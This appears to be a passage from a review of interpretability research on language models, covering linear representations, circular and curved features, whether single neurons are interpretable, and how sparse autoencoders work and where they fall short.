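Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer. They added its activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activation for a picture of both. Adding the pixels of the first two pictures gives only a blurry mixture. The effect was statistically significant, but they tested only ten examples, and the test can't show that the network met the theorem's assumptions.

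*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linear structure to next-word prediction and the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to favour certain solutions among those that fit the data equally well. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems about next-word prediction apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for this mismatch.

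Frequency in the training data may matter too. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear maps from subject to object for relations whose terms often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

### Roles, circles and curves

A sum of concept vectors leaves out order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. To encode the sequence 2, 1, 7, a network could treat "7 in third place" as a separate concept, but then the vector for "7 in third place" would have no systematic relation to the vector for "7 in second place". Sentences would require an enormous number of such concepts.

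Zhang and McCoy propose that networks combine a vector for the content, the filler, with a vector for its position, the role:

h = f(2) ⊗ r(first) + f(1) ⊗ r(second) + f(7) ⊗ r(third)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 3) is a table with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). A later layer can recover the filler in third place by multiplying h by a vector whose dot product with the role "third" is 1 and with every other role is 0. The activation is still a sum, and linear probes still work, but each term combines a filler with a role, a structure that the plain hypothesis doesn't include.

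Zhang and McCoy tested this by building approximations of networks' activations from fillers and roles. When they replaced the real activations with these approximations in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, the output stayed correct 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the approximations accounted for over 90% of the variance in the activations of models built to represent whole texts, and over 60% for ordinary language models. The sentences all had the same form, and the researchers chose the roles, so we don't know how well this would work for ordinary prose.

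Other concepts seem to need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because each can vary independently. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position to two values. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

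Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so that a late hour on Monday lies part of the way to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found strong evidence against this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an early-layer activation around the circle had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour at which the model predicted a train would leave, while moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted time by an hour or two.

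So the continuous circle was largely a curve that researchers had drawn through seven points. A real curve is more plausible for quantities with many values. If a network stores numbers along a curve, a weighted sum of its activations can be highest at 40 and lower at both 20 and 60, which is impossible if it stores them along a straight line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width, it tracks the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Lee and colleagues also list studies that found spirals for numbers in addition problems.

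A model's estimates of a quantity can also form a curve. In 2026 Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model's predictions came to match their mean and spread. As the researchers varied the mean, the activations traced out a curved path. Pushing an activation in a straight line towards a higher mean, as a single steering vector does, also made the predictions more spread out, whereas moving it along the curved path changed the mean and left the spread almost the same.

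### Some concepts or nearly all

Lee and colleagues distinguish the weak hypothesis that some of the concepts a network uses are directions from the strong one that all of them are. If "direction" means a single line, the circles and curves refute the strong hypothesis, though nearly all concepts could still be directions. Engels and colleagues keep the idea of a sum but allow each term to have several dimensions, so a circle is no longer an exception. But in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an exception to this version too, in small recurrent networks that can encode a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction.

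The weak version is well supported, but it is hard to see what could refute it, because a defender can reply that any counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should specify the model, the layer, the concept, the data, and whether the concept is merely decodable or the model uses it. A claim of decodability means that a weighted sum predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance. This claim holds for "mine" in the Othello network but fails for "black".

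*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For instance, angles between concepts are meaningful if two sets of activations count as the same only when a rotation turns one into the other, but not if any invertible linear map is allowed.

None of the theorems can establish that a trained model stores its concepts as directions. The capacity bounds show that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training finds it. They also take the number of concepts and the number active at once as given, and nobody knows either for a real model. The theorems about training assume that text comes from a set of discrete or otherwise well-behaved concepts, which is part of what they would need to show.

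In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sums of a few concept vectors, and the inputs contain every combination of concepts in enough variety, then the set of concepts is essentially unique. Any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many concepts for a single input. They compare this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" for a tree beside a sidewalk, which shortens the description of that scene but makes it harder to describe a tree standing alone. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such concepts exist. Real text also lacks many combinations, since a poodle is always a dog.

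Peng and colleagues therefore derived predictions they could test with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. If the concepts exist, larger autoencoders should find most of the features that smaller ones find, plus rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This overlap is good evidence that the features reflect something stable in the vectors, but a stable feature may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

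## What single neurons respond to and do

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder separately, and its features only approximate what the original network computes. Neurons, by contrast, are small units of the network itself. If each neuron responded to one nameable concept, people could read many of a model's concepts straight from its activations. In some studies from late 2026, researchers argue that this mostly works for language models, though for several years most researchers had thought it was hopeless.

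Training is more likely to line concepts up with single neurons than with single numbers in the residual stream, though it isn't guaranteed to. If someone rotated every residual-stream vector and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, the model would make essentially the same predictions, so none of the vector's individual numbers is special. Doing the same to the neurons' values would break the model, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

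### How to interpret a neuron

A neuron reads the residual stream through a fixed set of weights and produces one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by that number, back to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study which inputs make a neuron fire, or what it adds when it fires. Most have started with the inputs:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
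2. Collect the passages with the strongest activations. A person or a language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Colorado".
3. Test the description on new passages. In a detection test, a judge who has only the description predicts which passages will make the neuron fire. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the activation at each token.

The third step is necessary because the passages that activate a neuron most strongly usually have several things in common. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists what can go wrong when researchers look for programming constructs in the neurons of code models. Real code that contains a loop, for example, also differs from other code in its length, its variable names and the constructs that tend to accompany loops. The paper addresses this by comparing three sets of inputs: code with the construct, code in which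 the same token plays a different role, and ordinary code. The word "for" might begin a loop in the first set and appear in a comment in the second. The third set shows how the neuron normally behaves, which earlier studies often didn't measure.

Newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 have neurons with two sets of reading weights, u and v:

activation = SiLU(u·h) × (v·h), where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

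The first factor acts as a gate. If u·h is 4 and v·h is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If u·h is −4 instead, it is only 0.14. A strongly negative activation adds the output vector in reverse, so it can have quite a different effect from a positive one. Some researchers therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and call them poles.

### From concept detectors to polysemantic neurons

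In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for labelling units in image networks. They took images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as "dog" or "wheel", and compared these areas with the areas where each unit was most active. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions covered. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a dog covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold. But far fewer units passed when they rotated the activations at random, so the low threshold alone didn't explain the match between units and concepts.

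In the same year, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

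Other neurons were harder to label. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one possible cause of it. For instance, suppose a network has two neurons and stores "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron fires for both, but there is no superposition, because the network stores only two concepts in two dimensions and their directions are perpendicular.

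By 2023, evidence from language models suggested that few single neurons were interpretable. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then simulate the neuron's activations from that description alone. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and is now at the AI company Goodfire, wrote in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the study's most generous measure. A low score could mean either that the neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had described it badly.

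### What counts as one job

Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how far into the weaker activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing.

One neuron described in the essay fires most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also reported some unrelated functions for it, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often firing because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

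Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining polysemanticity. A V shape common to cat faces and car fronts supposedly explains the cat-and-car neuron in a similar way.

These explanations make the 90% hard to compare with the 1.7%. The OpenAI study measured how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations. Cammarata mainly asks whether the things that activate a neuron belong together for a reason. The "iy" neuron passes Cammarata's test, but someone given only the description "the letters iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". A sufficiently inventive researcher can link almost any two things, so Cammarata's test also needs a check that the proposed link predicts something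 new.

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence that the networks themselves can differ. Researchers who first studied the model found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Retraining the original architecture still produces messy late layers, so better tools for looking at neurons can't be the whole explanation. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the small networks used broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

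Work on other older networks has been less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were more complete and easier to understand when based on principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) than when based on neurons. In the last MLP of GPT-2 small, *Darkness Visible* (2026) names 27 neurons and classes about 3,040 as entangled. The 27 mostly help route information, while the rest carry the content, so most nameable concepts would presumably be among the entangled neurons. Cammarata could argue that newer architectures are cleaner, and the InceptionV1 experiments support this for images. For language models, nobody has separated the effect of architecture from the effect of different standards for "interpretable".

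Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire use a definition that relies less on judging whether two texts share a subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced, each time a neuron fired, which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the occasions with similar connections and called each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation.

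In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their definition is an improvement because it is based on what the network does with the neuron, but the number of modes still depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same mode.

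### How many neurons a model needs at once

An explanation of a single prediction would be unmanageable if it had to mention every neuron, even if each had a clear label. Tigges and colleagues therefore measured how many neurons they could turn off without making a model's predictions much worse. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

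The silenced neurons were still useful, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small is partly subjective. If the loss were 2 nats per token, that increase would lower the probability the model typically gives to the correct token by about 6%. An average can also hide much larger increases on rare kinds of text.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and looked for the smallest number of neurons that would stay within it. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed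 still went up:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The greater number of layers in larger models explains only part of the increase. In Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed per layer also rises about sixfold. So the neurons of larger models are more selective, as Tigges and colleagues would expect, but a complete account of one prediction involves more of them.

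The 92.2% also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. A more efficient procedure, which ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, needed to keep 12%.

The router may also contribute to the neat results, because it sorts the tokens so that each expert receives a narrower range of them. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to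 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check there.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. AI agents studied each neuron, ran experiments on it and wrote a description. Using only the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated the neuron.

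Random text makes this test fairly easy, since hardly any of it relates to Colorado. A harder test would use passages on related topics, such as Utah or skiing. An accuracy of 95% would also be too low to find a neuron's firings in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of the rest. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

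Two further tests are more demanding. In the first, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a judge had simulated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence. In the second test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely happened to fit the original examples.

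All of these results depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that we interpret models to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions need testing on unfamiliar inputs. The essay suggests gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, system prompts, and sequences that follow a newly invented rule that the model must work out from the prompt. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than we could by just reading the prompt. An explanation that a neuron fires on "Colorado" when the prompt mentions Colorado doesn't meet this standard.

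### What a neuron adds to the computation

A neuron can respond to a confusing mixture of inputs and still make a simple contribution to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The word "John" doesn't appear in an automated description based on the neuron's inputs.

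Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors using the J-lens, an Anthropic method that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output. The J-lens averages these estimates over many positions in many texts and uses the average to produce a list of words for any output vector. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that very noisy estimates from some positions corrupt the average, so some neurons may look less coherent than they are.

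Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This shows that when a neuron fires, later layers usually receive one intelligible contribution from it. The neuron may still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. For example, a neuron could promote "John" when its activation is positive and "Tuesday" when it is negative, but never both at once. The result also doesn't measure how many unrelated situations make a neuron fire.

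They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without working out separately what outputs mean in each layer.

Neurons can also be the parts of a circuit, a traced set of connections that leads to a particular output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so an explanation that uses neurons need not involve more parts than one that uses those features. Based on this finding, they built a method that traces connections between neurons to find circuits with a causal effect.

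In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also uses neurons to steer models and to study methods meant to make models forget.

### From labelled neurons to an understanding of the model

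Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention, not all of it favourable. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

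Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published their measurements, which appeared in November. The 90% figure is still based on Cammarata's preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test it. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. Although a figure like 0.01% can't be very exact, because there is no agreed unit of understanding, accurate labels for individual neurons could still leave most of the computation unexplained.

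Cammarata estimates that 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have no explanation. If the same share of neurons in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had none, and these were active as often as the others, the model would rely on about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained neurons for every token. The other active neurons would have labels, but knowing the labels isn't enough to explain how the neurons jointly produce the next word. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

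Neurons seem to matter, at least for facts. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until many of its neurons are changed. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can interpret them individually, but no single neuron holds the fact.

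## Features learned without labels

A concept may involve many neurons and still have its own direction. Probes can find such directions, but only for concepts that researchers have thought of in advance and have labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that needs no labels. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions, out of thousands or millions. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one means only after training.

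### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, and training adjusts them together:

1. The encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b). It multiplies the activation h by a matrix with one row per feature, adds a constant for each feature, and sets negative results to zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature.
2. The decoder computes ĥ = W_dec f + c. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector.
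3. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second makes it costly to use many features.

The second term uses the sum of the strengths as a substitute for the number of active features, because gradient descent can't minimize a count that changes in jumps. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A newer design, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

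Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's rows are the same three vectors, and all the constants are zero. For the activation (2, 0.5), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, −0.8 and −1.6, so after the ReLU only A is active, with strength 2. The decoder returns (2, 0), which misses the 0.5. A different encoder could have reproduced the activation exactly by also using B:

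| Description of (2, 0.5) | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 2.375 A + 0.625 B | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

Training favours the description with two features when λ is small and the one with A alone when λ is large. Whether the 0.5 counts as a second concept or as noise therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

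There are more powerful methods than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for finding sparse descriptions of activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred SAEs partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder computes weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero, much as an MLP does.

### From 4,096 features to the Golden Gate Bridge

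Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features, many of which were much easier to describe than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar results, including a feature that fired almost only on apostrophes. It didn't fire on every apostrophe, since separate features covered those in words like "I'll" and in words like "don't".

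Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

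Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models write and test descriptions of them, as they do for neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write descriptions and use them to predict activations on new text. The predictions were considerably more accurate for 100 random features than for 100 random neurons. They also had the model grade how well a description fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

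Their best-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and even to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how that version's answers began to focus on the bridge.

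Another feature activates on errors in computer code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Holding the feature at a high value made the model output a false error message for correct code. Holding it at a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

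These experiments show that the directions can control the output in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily works, because activations at ten times the normal maximum never occur in ordinary use. Switching features off provides better evidence of this. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

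The label "Golden Gate Bridge" also fits only the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the feature also activates weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, but reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is a fair defence of the label as a description of the feature's effect on the output, but a poor defence of using the feature as a detector. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure how often a feature is inactive on text that fits its label.

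Many concepts had no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it occurred in text. The researchers estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features, while 65% of the features in their largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. An SAE can still represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining other features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Larger SAEs also split concepts more finely. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, and there may be no correct number.

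### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the concepts that a model uses, training it again should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

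Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE is therefore likely to miss many concepts that people could name. Older SAEs with the sum-of-strengths penalty had more features in common with each other than TopK SAEs did.

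Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found less instability. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable, because they used a different model, layer and matching rule (they compared only decoder vectors).

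The unstable features were less important. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often. Their labels were also less interesting. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the individual unstable features changed from one SAE to another, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. This would be expected if the SAEs used different axes for the same region. The circle for the days of the week, for example, lies in a plane, which many pairs of axes can describe equally well. The explanation is plausible, but the shared region is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable features filled about 60% of the available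 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

A partial remedy is to pool the features from several SAEs and build a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However, a convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature is a concept the model learned, since other researchers have obtained plausible labels for the features of SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

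### Broad features with holes

A second problem, feature absorption, follows from the penalty in the loss. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from 2024 work by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE has one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion". When the input contains "lion", both features should be active, but the general one may not be.

Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is a + b. Using both features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along a + b can reproduce the activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE therefore lowers its penalty by building the L into its "lion" feature and switching the general one off for that word. Someone who used the general feature to find words starting with L would get "lamp" but miss "lion", and could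 not tell from the feature's label that anything was wrong.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their own SAEs, though they note that the standard test for absorption may not suit SAEs trained on MLPs. The Matryoshka SAE, a newer design that seems to have reduced absorption substantially, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general features have to work without the specific ones.

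Liu and colleagues argue that SAEs apply their penalty to the wrong quantity. In their theorem, activations are sums of directions weighted by the logarithms of concepts' probabilities. If a concept is certainly present, its probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so a penalty that pushes these values towards zero pushes them towards the wrong value. They propose an autoencoder that penalizes the probabilities instead, and report that it has advantages over SAEs, though it relies on the same doubtful assumptions as the theorem.

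### Tests against plain probes

Nobody can grade an SAE's features directly without a list of the model's true concepts, so in 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs were useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline made the front page. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features alone. They expected this to help when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, because the probe would have fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

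On Gemma 2 9B, adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods brought no meaningful improvement, whether examples were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Plain logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes when labels were wrong or the probes were tested on new kinds of text.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use features from every token but ordinary probes still read only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

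A feature's label can be too broad. One feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A better label would have mentioned English, but nothing in the passages that the labelling model read indicated that the language mattered.

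At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on some methods for getting round a model's safety training and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new methods, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes on a single SAE feature did worse. Probes on a handful of features were almost perfect on familiar data but transferred less well to the new methods, the opposite of what they had predicted. Part of the gap came from information the SAE had lost, since even an ordinary probe's AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

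The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. They don't claim to know whether harmful intent is a single concept that the SAE failed to learn or a mixture of many concepts, in which case the SAE may have been working as intended.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

All of these tests supplied labels, which SAEs are designed to work without. Defenders of SAEs argue that their purpose is discovery. A probe for harmful intent can find only harmful intent, while the features active on a strange answer might include something nobody had thought to test for.

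Both sets of critics found some support for this in their own experiments. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data, which presumably also improved their linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. The feature did much better on the mislabelled sentences than a probe trained on the dataset, which had learned from the faulty labels.

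But Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same faults with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts where it activated most strongly or where its predictions differed from the labels. So SAEs can help make discoveries, but it is less clear that those discoveries require SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that more ambitious work on SAEs may be worthwhile, but warns against taking this as praise for current SAEs.

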